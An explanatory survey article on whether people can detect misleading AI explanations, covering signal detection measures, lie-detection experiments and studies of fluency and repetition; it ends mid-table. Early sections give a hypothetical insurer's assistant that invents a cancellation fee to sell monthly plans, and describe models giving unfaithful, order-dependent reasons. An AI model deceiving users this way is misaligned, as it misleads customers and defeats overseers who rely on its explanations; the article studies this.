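# Human ability to detect misleading AI explanations and arguments

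## What it means to notice a misleading explanation, and how noticing is measured

A misleading explanation leads a reader towards a false belief, whether or not anyone meant it to. Large language models, the programs behind assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, explain many of their answers, and people now read these explanations on subjects where they cannot easily check the answer, such as a drug interaction, a clause in a lease or a step in a proof. Research on how often readers notice misleading explanations draws on older psychology about lie detection and persuasion, on experiments in which people make decisions with an AI's advice, and on work in AI safety, where researchers worry that human overseers will approve what they cannot assess. Much of this research examines the suspicion that non-experts systematically fail to catch what is wrong with fluent, confident arguments.

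It is hard to test how well people notice misleading explanations. A reader who accepts a bad explanation may be unable to tell good explanations from bad ones, or she may tell them apart fairly well but accept them too readily. These problems call for different remedies, and counting her mistakes doesn't show which one she has. "Misleading" also covers several different faults, and a reader who is good at detecting one may be unable to detect another.

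### Four ways an explanation can mislead

Suppose a customer asks an insurer's AI assistant whether to pay 330 euros a year for a policy or 30 euros a month. Twelve monthly payments come to 360 euros, so paying yearly is cheaper.

The most obvious fault is a false conclusion. The assistant answers, "Pay monthly. Twelve payments of 30 euros come to 320 euros, which is less than 330." Anyone who multiplies will catch the error. A customer who is in a hurry or does not much care about ten euros will not multiply, even though she knows how.

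An answer can also reach a true conclusion by faulty reasoning. Suppose an AI correctly advises a customer to pay yearly, but explains that a single payment always costs less than several. That rule is false, and a customer who applies it later will overpay at a company that gives a discount for monthly direct debit. A reader who already agrees with the conclusion, or looks it up and finds it correct, has little reason to check the reasoning. An experimenter who scores only the final answer will also miss the error.

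An explanation can be factually correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant whether to pay for insurance monthly or yearly, and it replies, "Pay yearly. Twelve payments of 30 euros come to 360 euros, and 330 is less." The arithmetic is right, but this assistant recommends whichever option the customer mentions first. If she had typed the two prices in the opposite order, it would have recommended monthly payment and given some other reason. More time, stronger motivation or expertise in insurance would not help her notice the problem, because nothing in the text reveals it. She could find it only by asking again with the order reversed.

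The final example is a deliberate lie. An insurer's assistant tells a customer, "Pay monthly. The yearly plan carries a cancellation fee of 50 euros." No such fee exists. The insurer has instructed the assistant to sell monthly plans, and without that instruction it recommends the yearly one. The customer lacks the knowledge to notice the lie, because nothing in the statement is odd and only the policy document would show that there is no fee.

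It is disputed whether a language model can lie in the ordinary sense, because lying usually requires a speaker who does not believe what he states and intends someone else to believe it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid this problem by defining deception in terms of behaviour. They count a system as deceptive when it manipulates people by inducing false beliefs, and reserve "strategic deception" for a system that can give true output but selectively gives false output when particular rewards or instructions favour it. The insurer's assistant fits the definition of strategic deception. If the model had garbled another company's terms instead, the same sentence about the fee would have been an incidental falsehood. The customer can discover that there is no fee, but she cannot tell which of the two happened, because the words are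 identical.

An explanation can have several of these faults at once (most lies also have a false conclusion), but a checker needs different evidence to find each one. The checker can find a false conclusion by comparing it with the facts, and faulty reasoning by examining the steps. To find an unfaithful explanation, the checker has to see what the model does with other inputs, and to find a lie, the checker has to see what it does under other incentives.

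### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can misrepresent how a model reached its answer without anything in the text revealing it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their example of the worst case, a judge reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and wrongly believes the explanation shows how the program reached that prediction.

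Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. A reader who could see whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People's ratings of explanations measure plausibility. Showing that people decide better with explanations than without them does not establish faithfulness either. A system could highlight words in the input as its supposed reasons, marking random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system works.

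Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models widen the gap, because training on human text and human feedback makes them good at producing reasons that people find coherent. They reprint an example in which a model of that period had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw-in" was plausible. The model answered that it was plausible because throw-ins are common in football. When the labels of the two options were swapped, the model answered that the sentence was implausible. Its explanation was that goalkeepers and defenders usually take throws and midfielders do not. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who knew little about football and saw only that one.

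Researchers have since tried many indirect tests of faithfulness, such as cutting a model's reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it and watching whether the answer changes, but none has become the standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. The same uncertainty applies to reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that checking a trace for flawed or deceptive reasoning is useful for safety only if the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. Experimenters can score human readers more reliably on whether they notice false conclusions and faulty steps, because somebody knows the right answer.

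### Detection rate, false alarm rate and d′

Take 100 explanations, 20 of them flawed. A reader who accepts every one is right 80 times out of 100 and has noticed nothing.

Two numbers repair this. The detection rate is the share of flawed items that a reader flags as flawed; the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that she wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, combines them. The theory assumes that each explanation gives the reader some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for flawed explanations than for sound ones but with a good deal of overlap, and that she flags whatever exceeds a threshold of her own. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

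d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell flawed from sound at all. Her response bias, the general readiness to accept or reject, is a matter of where she puts the threshold. Its usual measure is c, the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed; a positive c means reluctance to flag. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas. Four invented readers of the same 100 explanations show how they work:

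| Reader | Flawed items flagged (of 20) | Sound items flagged (of 80) | Judgements correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0 | – |
| Lenient | 12 | 16 | 76% | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Suspicious | 16 | 32 | 64% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 20% | 0 | – |

The formula for d′ can't be used for readers who accept or flag everything, because z(0) and z(1) are infinite, so most researchers set d′ to zero in those cases. The reader who accepts everything has the highest percentage correct despite noticing no flaws, while the reader who flags everything has the highest detection rate. The lenient and suspicious readers differ by twelve percentage points in accuracy but are equally good at telling flawed explanations from sound ones.

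The distinction affects which remedies work. Stanislaw and Todorov cite factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in response bias, so remedies for declining discrimination would fail. Likewise, a warning that AI explanations are often wrong might turn the lenient reader into the suspicious one, but it would not by itself help anyone see which explanations are wrong.

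Research on false news headlines, which has far more data than research on misleading AI explanations, suggests that different factors affect people's ability to tell true from false and their general readiness to call something true. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, a time limit lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 69.6% and estimated discrimination from 1.44 to 1.17, but did not change the general readiness to call headlines true. Familiarity seems to affect that readiness. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, an analysis of 256,337 judgements from 31 studies, familiarity was associated with a bias towards calling news true. Headlines are short and contain little argument, so the sizes of these effects may not transfer to AI explanations.

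*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same analysis to AI oversight, with five language models rather than people as the overseers. Each model judged restaurant recommendations, some of which broke exactly one of the user's requirements, and was always shown the customer review that exposed the fault. The recommendations came with more or less elaborate accounts of careful checking. As the accounts became more elaborate, detection of faulty recommendations stayed between 99.3% and 100%, but rejection of correct ones rose, from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift in response bias. But when detection is at its ceiling, any rise in false alarms also lowers the computed d′, so the two raw rates are a safer guide than d′ or the measure of bias. The models were also shown the evidence that disproved a faulty recommendation,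 which a lay reader of an AI explanation tends to lack.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that d′ is free of response bias only if both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and simple flag-or-accept data cannot show whether they do. A forced choice, in which a judge reads two opposing answers and must pick one, avoids some of this problem because it involves no threshold. The percentage of correct picks then measures discrimination, provided the judge does not favour one side beforehand.

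### What a flag is worth

The lenient reader flagged 28 explanations, of which 12 were flawed, so a flag from her is right 43% of the time. That figure depends on her abilities and also on how many flawed items there were to find. If p is the share of flawed items, then

share of flags that are right = (detection rate × p) ÷ (detection rate × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p))

Consider a reader who flags 60% of flawed explanations and 20% of sound ones. In an experiment where half the explanations are flawed, three out of four of her flags are right. Where only 2% are flawed, about one in seventeen is right, although her d′ is the same because it depends only on the two rates.

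Planting flaws in half the items is convenient for the statistics, but it makes a reader's flags look far more useful than they would be with a system that is usually right. Outside the laboratory, if sixteen of every seventeen flags are false alarms, a reader has good reason to raise her threshold for flagging. Her detection rate then falls, even though she is no worse at telling misleading explanations from sound ones. An accuracy figure, such as the well-known 54% from lie-detection research, is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the statements were lies.

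### Outcomes that do not convert into one another

Many experiments do not ask readers to flag anything. The customer who reads about the invented cancellation fee, for example, thought beforehand that paying yearly was 80% likely to be the better buy, and now thinks it 60% likely. Her belief has moved 20 points in the wrong direction, but she still pays yearly, so the lie failed on a measure of acceptance. On a questionnaire, she rates her trust in the assistant five out of seven because it was quick and polite. When a friend asks what was wrong with the answer, she says the arithmetic looked odd.

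A good argument should change a reader's mind, so a shift in belief after a false argument is hard to interpret without knowing how far a sound argument on the same question would have moved the reader. Acceptance of an AI's answer also has to be compared with what the person would have done unaided, since they might have made the same mistake without the explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) makes this comparison in two ways. Where the data include people's first decisions, it counts only the cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. Elsewhere, it compares people who saw the advice with people who did not. Overreliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, is also a measure of acceptance, and a high rate can result from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers or from a readiness to accept nearly anything.

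Reported trust is usually an attitude to the system as a whole. Someone may reasonably trust an assistant that is right nineteen times in twenty and still catch the one wrong answer. Finding the faulty step is the most demanding measure, because a suspicious person can flag the right item for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues scored this separately as a "right-reason hit", and in 98% of catches their overseers named the requirement that the recommendation actually broke. Human readers with harder material and no disproof on the screen could do much worse, and a detection rate alone would not reveal it. A 20-point shift in belief, a 60% detection rate and a trust rating of five out of seven cannot be converted into one another, so a study that reports one of them cannot confirm or refute a study that reports another.

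Even studies that measure the same outcome may label it in opposite ways. Research on misinformation commonly treats truth as the thing to find, so a "false alarm" in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* means believing a falsehood. In *Beyond AI advice* it means accepting wrong advice. The detection rate as defined above is 100% minus such a false alarm rate, and the false alarm rate by that definition is 100% minus the "hit rate". The value of d′ is the same under either labelling, but c changes sign.

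## Lie detection experiments between people

Psychologists were testing how well people notice lies decades before AI systems explained their answers. In most of their experiments, some volunteers, the senders, lie or tell the truth about an opinion, an event or something they have just done. Other volunteers, the judges, watch, hear or read each statement once and say whether it was a lie. The judges have never met the senders and have nothing to check the statements against.

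Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents that reported lie detection experiments, with 24,483 judges in all. In a typical study, 41 judges assessed 16 statements, each from a different sender and a little under a minute long. Usually half of the statements were lies. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

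These figures amount to a detection rate of 0.47 and a false alarm rate of 0.39, which gives a very low value for discrimination:

d′ = z(0.47) − z(0.39) ≈ −0.08 + 0.28 = 0.20

Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each group of judges and got an average of 0.24. The judges also had a truth bias, believing about 57% of the statements although only half were true.

Groups of judges differed far more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell lies from truths. Groups that caught more of the lies also tended to disbelieve more of the truths (the correlation between accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths was −0.53). The share of statements a group believed had almost no relation to its overall accuracy.

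The same abilities are even less useful in ordinary life, where people mostly tell the truth. If a judge with these average rates heard 2,000 statements, of which 100 (5%) were lies, she would correctly identify 47 of the lies but also mistake 741 of the 1,900 truths for lies. Only 47 of the 788 statements she called lies (6%) would actually be lies, slightly more than the 5% expected if she picked statements at random.

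### Faint cues and similar judges

In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Hartwig and Bond tested whether people detect lies poorly because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few signs to find.

People have wrong ideas about how liars behave. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) cites a survey of 58 countries. In 51 of them, most respondents thought that avoiding someone's gaze was an accurate sign of guilt, but gaze has no established connection with lying. Correcting such ideas would not improve lie detection much if liars and truth-tellers behave almost alike. The paper reports that Hartwig and Bond's analyses favoured this similarity, rather than people's wrong ideas, as the explanation for poor lie detection.

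*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003), the largest collection of evidence on signs of lying, combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible cues. Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming than truth-tellers, and their stories were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. Many other behaviours had weak links to lying or no discernible link. Even the weak links may be overstated. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) describes simulations by Timothy Luke showing that small samples and a tendency to publish mainly positive results could have produced the existing literature even if every cue were useless. Brennen and Magnussen conclude that psychologists should stop looking for non-verbal signs, though their argument does not cover what liars say.

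If some people were gifted lie detectors, a judge who did well on some statements would tend to do well on others. Psychologists measure this consistency with a reliability coefficient, which is near 0 when scores on different statements are unrelated and near 1 when they agree closely. *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018) cites a later meta-analysis by the researchers who produced the 54% estimate. Reliability was 0.22 for judges' accuracy, 0.75 for their readiness to believe, and 0.81 for senders' tendency to be believed, whether or not they were lying. So judges differ consistently in how trusting they are, and senders in how credible they seem, but hardly any judge is consistently better than others at telling lies from truths. The best individual judges scored about 75%, which, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*, is no higher than the luckiest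 of that many people would score by guessing.

Professional experience makes little difference to how well people detect lies. Cash and colleagues cite average accuracies of 54.5% for people such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, and 53.3% for novices. Brennen and Magnussen also discuss studies that used police interviews with suspects in serious crimes. Accuracy there was not much above chance either, which suggests that professionals don't do poorly in laboratory experiments just because the lies are trivial.

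### Truth-default theory

The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the truth bias with truth-default theory. According to his summary in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (Levine, 2019), people passively accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. Disbelief takes deliberate thought. Levine regards this default as useful, even though it lets an occasional lie succeed, because people could hardly cooperate if they had to examine every statement before acting on it.

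Other psychologists explain the truth bias differently. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because they would be calling the speaker a liar, which is a serious accusation. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) describes Chris Street's account, which treats belief as an informed guess. When a statement offers no good clues, people rely on what they know about the situation. If they expect lies, the truth bias can turn into a lie bias.

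Laboratory results do not settle which account is right. Asking judges whether a statement is a lie gives them a reason for suspicion, so the 57% of statements they believed is a poor measure of how often people believe others when nobody has raised the question. In the example with 2,000 statements, a judge with laboratory rates disbelieves 39% of honest people, far more than people do in an ordinary working day.

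Levine also objects that other researchers often describe 54% accuracy as no better than chance. With so many judgements, the average is quite certainly above 50%, and the standardised effect, about 0.4, is larger than most effects in social psychology. The effect is this large partly because it is calculated by dividing the small advantage over chance by the spread in judges' accuracy, which is also small. The advantage is of little use to someone judging a single statement.

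His more important objection is that the 54% figure applies only to experiments in which judges must decide on the spot, lies are as common as truths, and judges cannot use evidence, motives or the plausibility of the content, so they have to rely on how the sender behaves. Outside the laboratory, people mostly find out about lies in other ways. Junger and colleagues cite a study in which people recalled how they had discovered a lie. Information from third parties accounted for 32% of the discoveries and physical evidence for 18%. Only 15% of the lies were discovered as they were told, and about 40% took more than a week to discover. Because people cannot recall lies they never discovered, the study doesn't show how many lies people catch.

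### What raises accuracy

Judges are slightly better at telling whether a speaker is lying if they have seen or heard that person before. In the experiments that tested this directly, judges with this exposure were right 55.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% for judges without it, according to Bond and DePaulo. Across the wider literature, however, judges also tended to believe familiar speakers more.

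Better questions help more. Interviewers can make lying harder by asking for a story in reverse order or by giving the speaker a second task to do meanwhile. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites an average accuracy of 71% for such interviews and 56% for ordinary ones. Interviewers can also ask for something a liar has not prepared, such as a drawing of the room where the event supposedly took place. Cash and colleagues cite a study in which the answers to unexpected questions were enough to classify 80% of liars and truth-tellers correctly. In their own experiments, speakers who had rehearsed a description three times were harder to judge than speakers who had given it once. Rehearsal also made true descriptions more believable, so a polished delivery was not a sign of either honesty or lying.

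A judge can also assess the words alone. Trained coders who score transcripts for features such as the amount of detail reach about 70% accuracy, according to Loconte and colleagues. Counting only details that someone could in principle verify is equivalent to about 60% accuracy. Honest speakers tend to give more of these details, presumably because they don't mind being checked. The figures for manual methods may be too high, because researchers have often used small samples and tested a scoring rule on the same statements they used to derive it.

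Knowing what a particular deception looks like also seems to help people detect it. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, most of it online. Of the 958 who had faced an attempt without falling for it ("near victims"), 69% said that they had recognised it as fraud. Knowledge of fraud was associated with a lower likelihood of losing money (by a factor of 0.43). All the other strategies, including general distrust and looking for more information, were associated with a higher likelihood, by a factor of 1.6 or more. Looking things up is not necessarily harmful, because people who recognise a scam at once have no need to do it, and because the survey asked victims what might have saved them but asked near victims what had. Still, distrust without knowledge was not associated with avoiding losses, which fits the laboratory finding that suspicious judges are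 not more accurate.

Levine finds little support for the hope, held by some psychologists, that people sense lies unconsciously and that intuition would therefore succeed where deliberate judgement fails. Judges are more confident when they assess truths than when they assess lies, but this difference (about 0.3 standard deviations) is no larger than the difference in their explicit verdicts (about 0.4). Other researchers have also failed to replicate some of the main results on unconscious detection.

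### Machines that detect human lies

Computers might find signs of lying in text that people miss. Loconte and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of attempts to do this and combined the results of 3,653 models, from simple word counts to large language models. The models averaged 74.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Newer techniques have brought little improvement, and large language models did slightly worse than older statistical methods, perhaps because researchers mostly asked them for a verdict without training them for the task. Because trained human coders and special interview techniques reach similar accuracy, Loconte and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 70 to 75% for detecting lies from words.

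The evidence for such a ceiling is still weak. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and only 24% of the models were tested on data from a different source than their training data. The most widely reused collection combines genuine hotel reviews from a travel website with fake ones that researchers paid workers to write, so a program can score well by learning where a review came from. Accuracy also varies widely with the material. The review's statistical model predicts 62% for in-person experiments and about 80% for online ones. An average over such different tasks may hide a higher limit for some and a lower one for others.

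Language models that judge statements without special training resemble human judges fairly closely. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four such models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess 700 statements from earlier studies. In half of the runs, the model could consult academic papers on one of seven theories of deception. The papers did not help the models tell lies from truths, as accuracy was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without. The choice of theory did affect the models' response bias, with the share of statements they believed ranging from 32% with a theory that tells judges to look for verifiable details to 88% with truth-default theory.

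A program with 74% accuracy would still greatly help a person with 54% accuracy, if the person followed its advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people each assessed ten written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. Each account appeared beside a verdict and confidence level from a supposed AI lie detector. The researchers had invented the detector and chosen its verdicts using the known answers, so that it was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others. All participants learned their detector's accuracy.

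The researchers measured performance as the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen truth receives a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing gives 0.5. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, AUC converts into discrimination by the formula d′ = √2 × z(AUC):

| | AUC | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector alone | 0.90 | 1.8 |
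| People with the accurate detector | 0.76 | 1.0 |
| Inaccurate detector alone | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| People with the inaccurate detector | 0.57 | 0.2 |

People with the accurate detector did much better than people with the inaccurate one, and probably much better than they would have done alone (the experiment had no unaided group). But they lost much of the advantage by changing the judgments of a detector that was usually right. The same paper describes an earlier experiment in which a program was 69% accurate on its own, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule or adjust it.

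Participants resisted the detector's accusations more than its verdicts of honesty. When it called a statement a lie, they moved its verdict towards honesty by an average of 19 points on a 100-point scale. When it called a statement true, they moved its verdict towards deception by only 5 points. They also departed further from more confident accusations, partly because a confident verdict lies near the end of the scale, far from any moderate answer. But this is also true of confident verdicts of honesty, and departures from those did not grow significantly with the detector's confidence. Truth-default theory and the social consequences of calling someone a liar could both explain the difference. Overconfidence also played some part, since participants who thought they were better than the detector departed further from its verdicts.

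### How much carries over to AI explanations

AI explanations usually come as text, without a face or a voice, but people seem to detect what little deception they can mostly from the words. In Bond and DePaulo's comparisons, judges who read transcripts did about as well as judges who heard the speaker, with or without video, while judges who watched silent video did close to chance.

A more serious difference is that an AI can be wrong without lying. The faint signs of human lying presumably arise because the speaker knows the truth and has to invent something else, perhaps while worrying about being caught. A model that garbles the terms of an insurance policy is not doing this, and even one that gives false output strategically need not become tense or vague. There is no reason to expect a model's false statements to carry the cues that DePaulo and colleagues catalogued. Questions that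 catch an unprepared liar may also work less well on a system that can answer almost anything fluently. Comparing a statement with independent evidence works for both people and AI.

Whether the truth bias carries over to AI explanations depends on what causes it. If people accept statements because they dislike calling someone a liar, they should find it easier to reject an answer from a machine. If they accept anything they read by default, they will accept AI explanations too. On Street's account, their acceptance would depend on how often they expect the AI to be wrong. Experiments with human senders cannot show which prediction is right, and when people resisted the AI lie detector's accusations, the accused were other people, not a machine.

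The 54% comes from experiments designed to give judges little to check. Explanations often give readers plenty to check, such as a sum they can redo without judging the writer's honesty. With enough time and knowledge, those readers could do far better than 54%. But a claim like the invented cancellation fee gives readers nothing to check and none of the signs that a nervous human liar might show, so even 54% may be too optimistic for such claims.

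## Experiments on fluency, confidence and prior belief in judging arguments

An argument gives readers more to evaluate than the short statements in most lie detection experiments, because they can check whether its reasons support its conclusion. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how often people do this. Many of their experiments vary something unrelated to the quality of the reasons, such as how often people have seen a claim or how confident the speaker sounds. If people's judgements change, they must be relying on something besides the reasons. They may still be able to distinguish good arguments from bad ones, because an irrelevant feature may shift only their response bias.

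### Reasons without content

The best-known of these experiments is reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a copier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request, some also heard "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone at a copier, and some also heard "because I'm in a rush". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

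| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Big favour | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people grant small favours out of habit when they hear something phrased as a reason, but think about the reason's content when the favour is larger.

With the empty reason, 14 of 15 people agreed to the small favour, compared with 9 of 15 without a reason, a difference of five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) puts the standard error of that 33-point difference at 14 points. The theory also predicts a larger effect for small favours than for big ones, but the standard error of that comparison is 19 points, so chance is a plausible explanation. With small and big favours combined,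 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with the empty one and 62.5% with the real one. The popular claim that any reason works as well as a good one therefore misdescribes even the original data.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) repeated the procedure with other reasons. People agreed less often when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the experimenter claimed to feel really sick. In two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait did worse than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the original result. These were only partial replications, because Folkes did not use exactly the same conditions. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

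Even if the result were solid, it would be weak evidence of how people judge arguments, because someone who lets a stranger copy five pages first may have noticed that the reason was empty and not minded waiting.

### Irrelevant neuroscience and the feeling of understanding

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations. One item was about the "curse of knowledge", the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which just restates the finding. Some versions added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge, which is irrelevant to the explanation. Novices and students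 in a neuroscience class rated bad explanations higher when they included neuroscience like this. Experts did not, and they rated good explanations with the added neuroscience lower.

Explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) tested the two features separately. On a scale from −3 to +3, neuroscience raised the average rating by 0.23 points, and extra length independently raised it by 0.22. Good explanations scored 0.71 points higher than bad ones, about three times the effect of either feature. A plain mention of "brain scans" raised ratings as much as naming scanning techniques and brain regions did.

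In another experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, about 260 people saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and chose the more satisfying one, or called them equal. They chose the good one in 63.5% of trials when neither contained neuroscience and in 72.0% when both did. When only the bad explanation contained it, the figure fell to 51.7%. People could still see the difference in quality when neuroscience was present, but it seems to have made whichever explanation contained it more satisfying. This made their choices worse when only the bad explanation had it.

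The 2008 experiments also suggested that neuroscience helps bad explanations more than good ones, which makes them harder to tell apart. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, found no significant sign of this in a preregistered online study of 430 people, although less expert readers again gave higher ratings to explanations with neuroscience. Experts were not significantly better than other people at separating good explanations from bad, and some readers with years in academic research gave a mere restatement two or three points out of three. Väth and colleagues also collected ratings of the "curse of knowledge" item from 887 students over 14 years. The students rated the good explanation highest when it came without neuroscience, but this pattern became stable only after about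 400 ratings, far more than the 81 novices in the original study could provide.

Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), in *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)*, combined 60 experiments with 13,088 participants and estimated that adding neuroscience to an explanation makes it more satisfying by an average of a quarter of a standard deviation. They also found signs of publication bias, and results varied so much that a new experiment could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one. Brain images have less effect than written neuroscience. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications of an earlier study in which brain images had made articles more credible, and found an effect close to zero.

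Bennett and McLaughlin found larger effects on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding than on how convincing they found the material or what verdict they gave as mock jurors. This matters because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, had participants rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. After writing out step by step how the devices worked, participants rated their understanding lower. The fall was much smaller for facts, procedures and film plots, where people more easily notice that they don't know something. They named this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, found a similar fall when people tried to explain how public policies work.

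None of these participants had to spot a false explanation, so the illusion is only indirect evidence about detection. A reader who wrongly thinks she knows how a lock works may see no need to examine an explanation of it. The experiments also suggest that readers can test their understanding with little effort by trying to explain the mechanism without looking at the text.

### Repetition and ease of reading

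People are more likely to believe a statement they have met before, a tendency known as the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes an early demonstration by Hasher and colleagues. Participants rated the validity of true and false statements, then rated a mix of new and repeated statements two and four weeks later. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

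In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They cite an earlier review in which 96% of studies reported significant results, a suspiciously high share, and they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. After this correction, repetition raised truth ratings by an estimated 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow bell curves, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect did not differ significantly between true statements (0.46) and false ones (0.33). Repetition therefore seems to make people more inclined to call statements true without much changing how well they tell true from false, as familiarity did in the research on news headlines.

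The usual explanation is fluency, meaning that a repeated statement is easier to process and people take this ease as a sign of truth. *Processing of veracity cues* describes an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz tested this without repetition, by printing statements on white paper in either black or yellow ink. People judged the black statements true more often than chance, whether or not they were true, and the hard-to-read yellow ones true at about chance. Ease of reading can be a reasonable cue, since, as *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out, a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people notice the ease more readily than its cause, which may be something irrelevant to truth, such as the color of the ink.

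Evidence that hard-to-read text makes people think harder is mixed. Alter and colleagues reported that a hard-to-read font improved people's answers to reasoning problems, but according to *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, other researchers have had difficulty replicating this.

Whether people judge a statement's truth when they first read it matters more. In the studies that Ye and colleagues reviewed, people who did this showed almost no illusory truth effect later (0.10, with a margin of error that included zero), while people who read passively showed an effect of 0.47. The protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements were false made no detectable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, so that they later rated it as less true than new statements, although simple labels did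 little.

The illusory truth effect also appears when people know the relevant facts, so knowledge does not reliably protect against it. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, with the largest increase at the second encounter. But most experiments use isolated statements that researchers choose because people are unlikely to know the answer, which leaves people little besides fluency to judge by. The average effect for news headlines was only 0.17, and repetition did not reliably increase belief in extremely implausible claims. Neither the isolated statements nor the headlines contain reasons that a reader could weigh.

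### Believable conclusions

Logic problems do contain reasons, and anyone can in principle check them without outside knowledge. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Consider this one:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises. They imply that some cigarettes, the cheap ones, are not addictive. They do not establish whether anything other than a cigarette is addictive. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things, both premises would still be true, but the conclusion would be false.

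Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave people valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions, and told them to judge only whether the conclusion followed. If rejecting an argument counts as flagging it, their acceptance rates can be turned into the measures from signal detection theory:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
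|---|---|---|
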